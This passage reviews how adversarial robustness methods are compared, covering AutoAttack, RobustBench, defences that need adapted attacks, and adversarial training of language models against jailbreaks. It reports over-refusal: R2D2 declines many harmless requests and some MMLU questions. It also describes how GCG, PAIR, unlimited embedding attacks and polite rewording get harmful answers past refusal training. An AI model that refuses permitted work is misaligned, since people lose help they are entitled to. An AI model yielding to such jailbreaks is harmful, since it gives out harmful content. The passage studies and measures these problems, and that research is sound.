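Few groups may have the computing resources for this procedure. At radius 2/255, the searches for the four methods took about 880 hours and the final verification about 3,900, with one graphics card in use at a time. That is more than six months for one dataset and one radius. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that such requirements could restrict the research to groups with large computing facilities.

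They reply that CTBENCH had already needed up to 250 runs per benchmark, and that the shorter limit of 100 seconds per image is enough to find the fronts on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the shorter limit reduces verification time about sixfold for MTL-IBP and sevenfold for SABR, not by the more than tenfold they describe. The total time, including the search, which the limit doesn't affect, falls by a factor of about 3.5 for MTL-IBP and 4 for SABR.

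The reply is weaker for TinyImageNet, where an accurate front required 250 seconds per image and training took most of the time. For MTL-IBP, the shorter limit saved 89 of nearly 1,800 hours, or 5%.

Reducing the number of trials would save more on such datasets, but it is riskier. Fifty trials per search usually approximated the front well, though some fronts improved noticeably after the seventy-fifth trial. Kaulen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to shorten the verifier's time limit first. They keep the long limit for final results, because certified accuracy still rises a little when the verifier has more time.

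Other groups can also reuse the finished Pareto fronts, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) released 145 trained networks with their reported accuracies in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*. Anyone can verify these networks, or compare a new method with them at equal clean accuracy, without repeating the search. However, Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test set, so the comparison would disadvantage a new method tuned on validation images.

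## Standard attack suites and public leaderboards

A trade-off curve is only as reliable as the attack used to measure robust accuracy. If the attack works badly on one method's networks, that method's whole curve moves up, and matching the tuning, seeds and computation does not correct the error. The field's main remedies are AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks used throughout the comparisons above, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with AutoAttack.

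### How a network can hamper an attack

Something as trivial as the scale of a network's outputs can cause gradient masking, the problem of gradients that don't lead an attacker to the damaging changes. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each label and picks the label with the highest score. PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If $y$ is the correct label, the gradient with respect to the image is

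$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If there are two labels, with scores of 3 for the correct one and 1 for the other, then $p_y$ is 0.88 and the two terms have weights of −0.12 and 0.12. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer to any image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the wrong label's probability is now about $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Both weights become zero, so the gradient is zero at every pixel and PGD never moves from its starting point.

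Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. Their best attack on the cross-entropy loss left the network's accuracy at 79.7%, while all four attacks together reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective.

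### The four attacks

AutoAttack combines attacks that tend to fail on different networks:

1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have increased the cross-entropy loss, or when the best loss found has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
2. The same procedure with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
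3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

The loss in the second attack is a variant of the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{a - b}$$

Here $m$ is the highest score among the wrong labels, and $a$ and $b$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss doesn't change.

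Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance and used them for every dataset and network, so a tester can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all four attacks on it, so the measured accuracy can be lower than under any single attack. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
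|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% | 68.7% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

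Adversarial interpolation was nearly 22 points more robust than PGD training in the published figures, but it is 7.6 points less robust under AutoAttack. A stronger PGD attack on the usual cross-entropy loss would not have exposed this, because interpolation is still far ahead under AutoAttack's first attack, which is of that kind. On the k-winners-take-all network, AutoAttack's FAB component fails completely, while its gradient-free attack works best.

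Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks, and 48 scored below their published robust accuracy. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. The one exception scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts. Since the original PGD and TRADES networks lost only about 3 points each, the weak tests in the original evaluations had favoured some newer methods over these baselines.

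A standard attack helps only if the software implements it properly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, scoring each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved across a range of perturbation limits. The self-adjusting PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. The paper traces such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss, so researchers need to name the implementation as well as the attack.

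AutoAttack also isn't suited to every comparison. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many properties of image classifiers, uses weaker attacks for its main results because AutoAttack reduces nearly all networks without robust training to below 10% accuracy, leaving little to compare. Weaker attacks are reasonable for ranking ordinary networks, but gradient masking is more likely to make a network look robust against them.

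### Weakening the training attack

Milder failures than those in the table can also mislead. Pang and colleagues tried the idea behind friendly adversarial training, which is to stop the training attack soon after it succeeds instead of running all its steps. They let the attack continue for one more step after each of two chosen epochs, and tried three pairs of epochs on a ResNet-18.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
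|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Weakened, epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
| Weakened, epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Weakened, epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

With the change at epochs 40 and 100, clean accuracy rises by 4 points and PGD accuracy falls by only 0.36 points. If each method has a seed standard deviation of 0.2 points, the drop in PGD accuracy could easily be due to chance. Testing only with PGD would therefore make the weaker training attack appear to improve clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

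Under AutoAttack, however, robust accuracy falls by 2.5 points, almost nine standard errors, and the other two settings show similar losses. PGD misses more adversarial perturbations on the networks trained with the weaker attack, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy grows from 5.1 to 7.2 points. These results don't suggest severe gradient masking, since PGD still causes the networks to misclassify many images.

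The weaker training attack may still be useful, because the model loses only about 0.6 points of robustness for each point of clean accuracy it gains. To judge that rate, researchers would have to compare the model with one trained on full-strength PGD at a smaller perturbation limit, measuring the robustness of both with AutoAttack at equal clean accuracy.

### Entry rules and current results on RobustBench

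*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides leaderboards for several datasets and threat models. To enter, researchers must have a public paper describing their method and share the trained network with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a network they have not received, but they mark the result as unverified.

They exclude three kinds of defence:

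- networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the pixel values
- networks with random components, which can give different answers to the same image
- networks that run an optimisation procedure on each image before answering

These kinds of defence often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and no standard test works well on all of them. The maintainers accept that the rules may keep out some good defences, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears.

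AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness even of networks that satisfy the rules, so the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced and ranks networks by it. The software warns users if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since a gradient-free attack should rarely find many adversarial examples that they missed. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this warning. Running Square Attack on it with 30 restarts instead of one lowered its accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

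In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a perturbation limit of 8/255 listed 98 robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network was first with 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, which modifies that same network after training, was second with 73.10%. Another network from Bartoldson and colleagues was third with 71.59%, followed by a network with a redesigned architecture at 71.07% and Wang and colleagues' network at 70.69%. No entry lists a publication date after 2024, which could mean that progress has slowed or that researchers submit fewer networks.

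### What the rankings leave free

RobustBench holds the attack, the threat model and the test images fixed, and anyone can download many of the listed networks and attack them again. Its results are therefore good evidence of how robust a particular network is. But researchers choose their own training data, network size, amount of computation, tuning and seeds, so a higher rank is weak evidence that the training method is better.

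The leaderboard has PGD-trained networks both above and below the original TRADES network, which is 67th with 53.08%. Rice and colleagues' PGD network is 65th with 53.42%, and Mądry and colleagues' is 79th with 44.04%. Rice and colleagues used early stopping and a higher weight decay, and their network is twice as wide as the other two.

A larger network alone can raise a method's leaderboard rank considerably. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues have three entries that use the same 100 million synthetic images. The smallest network ranks 37th with 58.50%, the middle one 19th with 63.38%, and the largest 12th with 66.10%.

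Readers can also misunderstand the extra-data column. RobustBench marks networks trained on additional real images but mentions synthetic ones only in a note. A reader who selects entries without extra data still sees the leading network, which trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The best entry that lists neither kind of extra data ranks 38th, with 58.09%.

Some pairs of entries match better. Two WRN-28-10 networks trained with 20 million synthetic images scored 67.73% and 67.31%, and the higher-scoring one used a new loss. If the seed standard deviation is 0.2 points, single runs of two equally good methods would differ by at least 0.42 points about one time in seven. Each group may also have submitted its best run, and the leaderboard doesn't list how many runs or settings a group tried. If both networks are available for download, a paired count of the images on which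 they disagree would at least show whether one network is more robust than the other.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, objects that the leaderboard also doesn't show how accurate each network would be with ordinary training. He found that the CIFAR-10 entries were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture, and 7.9 points less accurate when he compared only exact matches. These gaps may understate the accuracy lost to robust training, because many of the robust networks trained on extra images that the ordinary ones didn't have. Bunzel also names MeanSparse as the most robust network, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a better attack lowers that to 73.10%.

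### Reusing the test images

Every CIFAR-10 entry is scored on the same 10,000 images, and some groups also use them to choose settings or checkpoints. Suppose that 98 networks are equally robust and that their scores vary by luck on these images, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best score would then be about 2.5 standard deviations, or half a point, too high, which is enough to change the order of entries with similar scores.

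Luck of this kind can't explain most of the progress on the leaderboard. The best entry rose from 65.87% in October 2020 to 73.71%, and even the best score among 10,000 equally good networks would overstate that network's accuracy by only about 0.8 points. This estimate assumes independent attempts, but groups copy each other's successful recipes, so small adaptations to the test images could accumulate over the years.

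Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images meant to resemble the original test set. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy there. This suggests that the rankings largely carry over to new images, but all the scores could still be somewhat inflated. The experiment also predates the networks now at the top. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so an accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is too large to detect half a point of inflation in one network.

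Researchers can also overfit to the reused attacks and networks. For years, developers of new attacks tested them mainly on the original PGD and TRADES networks. The leading attacks came to differ by only 0.03 to 0.04 points on the PGD network, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that some may have been fitted to these two defences. Developers of defences can overfit to AutoAttack by adjusting a defence until its score rises, even if they don't intend to mask gradients.

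### Defences that need their own attacks

Four entries on the RobustBench leaderboards add a component to an existing robust network, so each can be compared directly with that network alone. The last column shows the result of an attack adapted to the component.

| Added component | Dataset | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
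| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE layer | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, AutoAttack shows a gain of 1.0 to 4.7 points that disappears under the adapted attack. For MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, the adapted attack replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation. The figures leave no evidence that the components help, but they don't prove harm either, because the original networks' accuracies are also only upper bounds. The automatic warning appears for the neural ODE entry but for none of the MeanSparse entries.

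*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that adjust the image or the network during classification, a kind the leaderboard normally excludes. All nine were less robust than originally reported. Four weakened an already robust network, and none clearly improved on ordinary adversarial training. They also increased the time needed to classify an image by a factor of 2 to 518.

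One of the nine was Hedge Defense, which shifts each image slightly before classifying it. Wu and colleagues reported that it raised a network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. They computed the attacks on the original network and then tested the defended one on the resulting images. Croce, Gowal and colleagues built an attack that took the shift into account. It reduced a defended network's accuracy to 61.0%, compared with 63.0% without the defence. On two other networks, the defence made almost no difference.

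Transferring AutoAttack's images in this way makes a defence look better than it is, because AutoAttack returns an image unaltered if it can't break the original network on it. For a network with 60% robust accuracy, most of the supposedly attacked images are therefore clean. When an attack does succeed, AutoAttack doesn't push the image further past the decision boundary, so a slight shift may bring it back.

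Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested transfer attacks on an earlier version of the neural ODE defence, built on a TRADES network that had 53.9% accuracy on its own. With images transferred from AutoAttack, the defended network scored 60.9%. When they transferred the most damaging change found for each image, including changes that had failed on the original network, the defended network scored 52.2%.

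Another defence adjusts each image to increase the network's confidence in its existing prediction. This can't correct a wrong prediction, so it shouldn't add robustness, but the defence's published robust accuracy was 79.2%. An attack that used only the predicted label, not the confidence, reduced the network's accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence.

No single attack was the best test for all nine defences, and according to RobustBench, adapted attacks can't be standardised. Newer tools automate parts of the evaluation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one found by automatic search. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that checks for gradient masking. It detected 11 of 12 known cases, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 64% to 100%.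 On ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the tool also found an average gap of 23.5 points when it took the worst result over several ways of limiting the change to an image.

AutoAttack nevertheless remains the standard tool, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes it that way. Croce and Hein proposed it only as a "minimal test", to which developers of unusual defences should add their own attacks.

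## Comparing adversarially trained language models

Language models have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because an attacker can write almost any prompt. Few groups can afford to train a language model from scratch, so they start from released models, which already differ widely in how easily an attacker can misuse them. This confound hardly arises with small image classifiers, which researchers usually train from random weights.

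### Training towards refusal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, passes the embeddings through its layers, and predicts the next token. The layers' intermediate results are called activations. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets a harmful answer anyway. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response judged harmful. A lower rate is better.

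In image training, the attacker looks for any change that raises the loss on the correct label. Attacks on language models usually aim at one particular harmful answer. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, $\hat y$ the harmful answer, and $f_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model gives $y$ in reply to $x$. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the training objective as

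$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_u}\Big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where the attacker chooses the change $\delta$ that makes $\hat y$ most likely. Inside the first bracket, one term makes the refusal more likely under attack and the other makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations $\mathcal{D}_u$ so that it stays useful. Without that term, a model can learn to refuse every prompt.

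The attack can change the prompt's text, its embeddings or the model's activations. R2D2 changes the text. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a benchmark of harmful requests. Its training attack, GCG, searches for tokens to append to the request. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so GCG has to try hundreds of candidates at every step, and one attack on a model with 7 billion weights takes about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics card. To save time, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests. At each training step it takes 8 of them, continues the search for 5 more GCG steps and updates the model. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

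Xhonneux and colleagues attack the embeddings instead. Since embeddings are just numbers, the attacker can follow gradients as PGD does with pixels, and 10 steps within a small distance of each original embedding are enough. The altered embeddings usually match no real text, so the researchers had to test whether the resulting robustness carries over to attacks that use real prompts. They call the method CAT. A variant, CAPO, drops the ordinary conversations and uses the original model $f_{\theta_0}$ as an anchor:

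$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}, \qquad L = \Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The loss is smallest when the model's preference for the refusal exceeds the original model's by a fixed margin, so strengthening the preference further does not reduce the loss. A smaller $\beta$ makes this margin larger.

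Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, alters a model's internal activations. Xhonneux and colleagues describe its attack as untargeted, meaning it doesn't aim at a particular harmful answer. In some cases, the training made a model more likely to stop responding to hidden triggers planted in its training data. Removing these triggers is a different goal from resisting jailbreaks, so attack success rates can't be used to rank the method against R2D2 or CAT.

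Circuit breakers are an alternative to adversarial training, because they use no attack during training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) penalise the model's activations on harmful text for pointing in the same direction as the original model's. On ordinary text, they penalise any distance between the two models' activations. The penalty on harmful text has its full weight at the start of training and half of it at the end, while the weight on ordinary text rises from zero. If this works, the model's output becomes incoherent when it begins a harmful answer, whichever attack caused it.

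### What went into each model

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral 7B, before any chat training | five chat models with 2 to 7 billion weights | mainly Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, Llama-3 8B Instruct |
| Harmful data | pool of 180 attacked requests | HarmBench's adversarial training set | same as CAT | machine-written requests with harmful answers |
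| Ordinary data | UltraChat | UltraChat | none | UltraChat and XSTest, plus refusals for Llama-3 |
| Training steps | 500 | 780 | 360 | 150 |
| Time on one A100 | 128 hours | about 42 minutes | about 19 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Tuning | one set of settings given | limited, some settings vary by model | limited, $\beta$ chosen in early trials | on attacks from HarmBench's validation set |
| Seeds | one figure per model | one run | one run | one figure per model |
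| Baselines | Zephyr 7B, Llama 2 Chat and others | starting models, R2D2 | starting models, R2D2 | starting models, R2D2 |

(UltraChat is a collection of ordinary conversations, and XSTest contains harmless requests that look harmful. The times for CAT and CAPO are the number of steps multiplied by the 3.2 seconds that Xhonneux and colleagues measured per step on a Mistral model.)

Xhonneux and colleagues state that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. They assumed that R2D2 trained for 2,000 steps, but Mazeika and colleagues give 500. Correcting only the number of steps reduces the factor from 299 to about 75 for CAPO, and from about 700 to 177 for CAT. The times in the table give a similar ratio for CAT, about 185. The saving is still very large, although part of the saved time may come from compressing the weights to 4 bits and training only small added matrices.

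*MixAT* (2025) builds on these methods by combining attacks on embeddings with attacks on text. It reports much more robust models than earlier methods produced, and faults those methods for relying on one kind of attack. R2D2's results partly support this criticism, because its gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG. To credit the improvement to the mixture, researchers would have to compare it with text-only and embedding-only training from the same starting model, with the same data and computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) continues the work on embedding attacks, again because searching for strong text attacks takes so much computation.

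### The starting model as a confound

Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAT to five models, which lets readers see how much the starting model matters. They tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests, using GCG and PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

| Starting model | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
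| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% |

(One of their tables labels the trained Zephyr model as CAPO, but the text and the list of settings identify it as CAT.)

In the same tests, GCG has a success rate of 0% against R2D2, and PAIR has a success rate of 60%. The text of the paper gives 40% for PAIR, but 60% agrees with Zou and colleagues' measurement of 59.9%. Xhonneux and colleagues compare R2D2 with their Zephyr model, against which PAIR's success rate is 50 points lower. This difference is too large to be due to the choice of requests. PAIR broke R2D2 on 24 of the 40 requests and the Zephyr model on 4. If the two models were equally robust, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 tries, even if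 PAIR never broke both models on the same request.

The claim that CAT is the more robust method is much weaker. Zephyr and Mistral Instruct both come from Mistral 7B, the model from which R2D2 also started, yet PAIR's success rates against the CAT-trained versions of these two models differ by 67.5 points. If Xhonneux and colleagues had chosen Mistral Instruct for the comparison, R2D2 would have been ahead by 17.5 points. The two CAT runs also used different limits on the training attack, 0.075 for Zephyr and 0.05 for Mistral, so the starting model may not explain the whole difference.

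All of the main published comparisons with R2D2 differ in more than the method:

| Comparison | Differences besides the method |
|---|---|
| R2D2 and Zephyr 7B (Mazeika and colleagues) | Zephyr had an extra stage of training on human or machine preferences |
| R2D2 and Llama 2 Chat (Mazeika and colleagues) | pretrained model, chat training, safety training |
| CAT on Zephyr and R2D2 (Xhonneux and colleagues) | starting model, number of steps, weight compression, tuning |
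| Circuit breakers and R2D2 (Zou and colleagues) | starting model, harmful data, ordinary data, tuning |

Mazeika and colleagues also changed the baseline between measures. They name Zephyr as the natural comparison for R2D2's robustness but compare its conversational ability with that of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, they report 6.0 for R2D2 and 6.5 for Mistral, and conclude that adversarial training can preserve general performance. Later measurements of R2D2 agree with theirs, but those of the baselines don't. Zou and colleagues give the same Mistral model 7.60, and Xhonneux and colleagues give Zephyr 7.28. R2D2 therefore trails by about 1.5 points, three times the original gap. (Zou and colleagues' text puts R2D2's decline at "over 8%", but their own figures imply 21%.)

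This loss also can't all be attributed to adversarial training. R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning, as Zou and colleagues note, and not the chat training that the Mistral and Zephyr baselines received. R2D2 averages 61.2% on six ability tests, compared with 65.4% for Mistral Instruct. Five-sixths of that gap comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where R2D2 scores 45.5% and Mistral 66.8%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, R2D2 is 2 points ahead. Differences in chat training could easily produce this pattern.

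The cleanest comparison in this literature is an ablation by Xhonneux and colleagues, who ran CAPO on Gemma and Phi-3 with the training attack switched off and everything else unchanged. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3. With the training attack on, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3. The gain in robustness must therefore come from the training attack and not from further training on refusals.

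The same ablation changes the estimate of how much ability a model loses when it is made robust. The CAPO model scored 2.6 points lower than the original Gemma on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But Gemma trained without the attack gained 9.4 points, so adding the attack lowered the score by 12 points. Phi-3 shows no such loss. Comparing a robust model only with its starting point can hide a loss of ability if the extra training would otherwise have improved the model.

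### Circuit breakers and their re-evaluation

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against nine attacks and against plain requests. The table gives some of the attack success rates for the models based on Mistral 7B.

| Test | Mistral Instruct | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Translated requests | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
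| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Mean of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 does slightly better against GCG, the attack it was trained against, and against translated requests, but circuit breakers do much better on average. The comparison doesn't show that rerouting activations is the reason for their lead. Zou and colleagues also used the circuit breaker data to train probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and stop an answer that looks harmful. The probes left the model unchanged. On five of the tests, the mean attack success rate was 80.6% for the original Mistral model, 19.0% with the simplest probe, 14.3% with a better one and 11.2% with circuit breakers. R2D2's mean on the same five tests was 30.7%.

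Much of the lead over R2D2 may therefore come from the training data, or from checking for harm throughout the answer. The probes had an easier test, though, since the attacker didn't know about them. Zou and colleagues found that protection depends on how close the training examples are to the kind of harm tested, which also suggests that the data contributed to the lead. They filtered out training requests that closely resembled HarmBench's, but a fair test of the method would still require training R2D2 or CAT on the same harmful and ordinary examples.

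A re-evaluation contradicted the result for the embedding attack. This attack has no limit on how far it moves the embeddings it adds, and no image classifier can resist an attacker without a limit. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, therefore found the low success rates suspicious and attacked the released models again. They changed the optimiser and the starting point of the search, and also judged 20 responses per request, taken at intervals during the attack.

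| Embedding attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama-3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' version | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| New optimiser and starting point, 20 responses judged | 100% | 100% |

They kept the original learning rate and tuned nothing. They also kept the original judge, and checked it by hand on 20 responses it had called harmful and 20 it had called harmless. It had wrongly called one response harmful and three harmless, so it probably didn't exaggerate the success rate.

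Schwinn and Geisler concluded that Zou and colleagues' claim of robustness to unlimited embedding attacks may be overestimated, and urged caution in reporting such claims, but they didn't conclude that circuit breakers are useless. Their attack also reached a 100% success rate on three ordinary models, so the weakness isn't specific to this defence. The attack requires access to the weights, so it is relevant mainly to openly released models and is unrealistically strong for a model behind a company's interface. They recommend the attack as a sanity check, because a low success rate suggests that it isn't working properly. Schwinn is also an author of CAT, a competing method, but anyone can repeat the test on the released models.

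A test that breaks every model can't rank them, so the comparison with R2D2 must also exclude the embedding row. The mean of the other nine tests is 9.1% for circuit breakers and 30.1% for R2D2, so the gap is almost unchanged at 21 points. The re-evaluation refutes one claim about the models but provides little evidence about their order under text attacks. Schwinn and Geisler mention early signs from other testers that simple hand-written jailbreaks also work against circuit breakers, but they had not yet run their own text attacks.

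### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%. Any method that makes a model refuse more often will therefore make it look more robust, even if the model is no better at recognising harm. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, calls measuring over-refusal crucial for comparing defences fairly, and points out that HarmBench and several other frameworks leave it out.

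R2D2's refusals depend partly on how a request is worded. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, such as for a story or a recipe, in the commanding style of HarmBench's harmful ones. Zephyr answered all of them and R2D2 answered 17. R2D2 often answered the same request when they phrased it politely. It also complied with 12.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests when the researchers made them more polite, without any attack, although GCG had failed on all of them in their original wording.

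This suggests that R2D2 partly learned to refuse a style of writing. This would help against GCG, which leaves the wording of the request intact, but not against PAIR, which rewrites it. R2D2's results under the two attacks fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that its training included GCG attacks and no PAIR attacks.

Standard ability tests can miss over-refusal. A chat model normally receives each message inside a chat template, a fixed frame that marks who is speaking. Researchers usually run safety tests with the template but multiple-choice tests like MMLU without it. R2D2 scores 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%, but it refuses most of Xhonneux and colleagues' harmless requests. When they put 5,700 MMLU questions inside the template, R2D2 refused 308 of them.

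Measured over-refusal also depends on the requests used. R2D2 refuses 57.5% of the harmless commands, 5.4% of the MMLU questions and, in Zou and colleagues' test, 10.6% of 500 real user requests from the WildChat collection. The Zephyr version of CAT answers about 99% of the harmless commands. (With 40 commands, the true figure must be 97.5% or 100%.) But it refuses 217 of the MMLU questions, or 3.8%, so its advantage over R2D2 on this test is small.

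On WildChat, circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. Zou and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases and, for the models with circuit breakers, also for incoherent text, because an interrupted answer may contain no refusal phrase. Searching for phrases alone would have made these models look more helpful than they are. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, would not be a fair test of these models because their training data included it.

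The system message, which is the set of instructions placed before a conversation, can distort the comparison. *AdversariaLLM* gives the example of a model adversarially trained with one system message. The model may look robust but overcautious with that message, and become less robust and less cautious with another. If researchers measure robustness with the first message and helpfulness with the second, they combine the best results of what are in effect two different models.

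### Comparing at equal usefulness

A rough yardstick helps to separate robustness from plain unwillingness to answer. Suppose that a model has attack success rate $a_0$ and answers a share $h_0$ of harmless requests. Someone could make it refuse more by picking requests at random and refusing those, harmful or not, until it answers only a share $h$ of the harmless ones. Its attack success rate would then be

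$$a = a_0\,\frac{h}{h_0}$$

A robust training method should do better than this random refusal. The table applies the formula to Xhonneux and colleagues' results, with the predicted rate in brackets.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% (32%) | 60% (37%) |
| CAT on Zephyr | 99% | 5% (74%) | 10% (87%) |
| Phi-3-mini | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
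| CAT on Phi-3-mini | 65% | 5% (17%) | 40% (27%) |
| CAPO on Phi-3-mini | 90% | 0% (23%) | 0% (37%) |

All four trained models beat random refusal under GCG. Under PAIR, R2D2 and the CAT version of Phi-3 do worse than random refusal, so they refuse many harmless requests for little or no protection against that attack. The comparison with random refusal is limited because R2D2 didn't start from Zephyr, each rate is based on 40 requests, and the harmless requests share a style that PAIR's rewritten prompts may not have.

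In these tests, CAPO on Phi-3 beats CAT on the same model in both columns and answers more harmless requests. But the methods also differ in their data, loss, training time and attack limit. Xhonneux and colleagues give different values for some of the attack limits in their text and tables, which makes the result hard to repeat exactly.

Comparing one model per method can't support a stronger conclusion, because CAPO's settings, like the TRADES weight, trade off robustness against usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying $\beta$ and the attack limit. The versions ranged from very robust with no remaining ability to slightly more able but less robust than the original.

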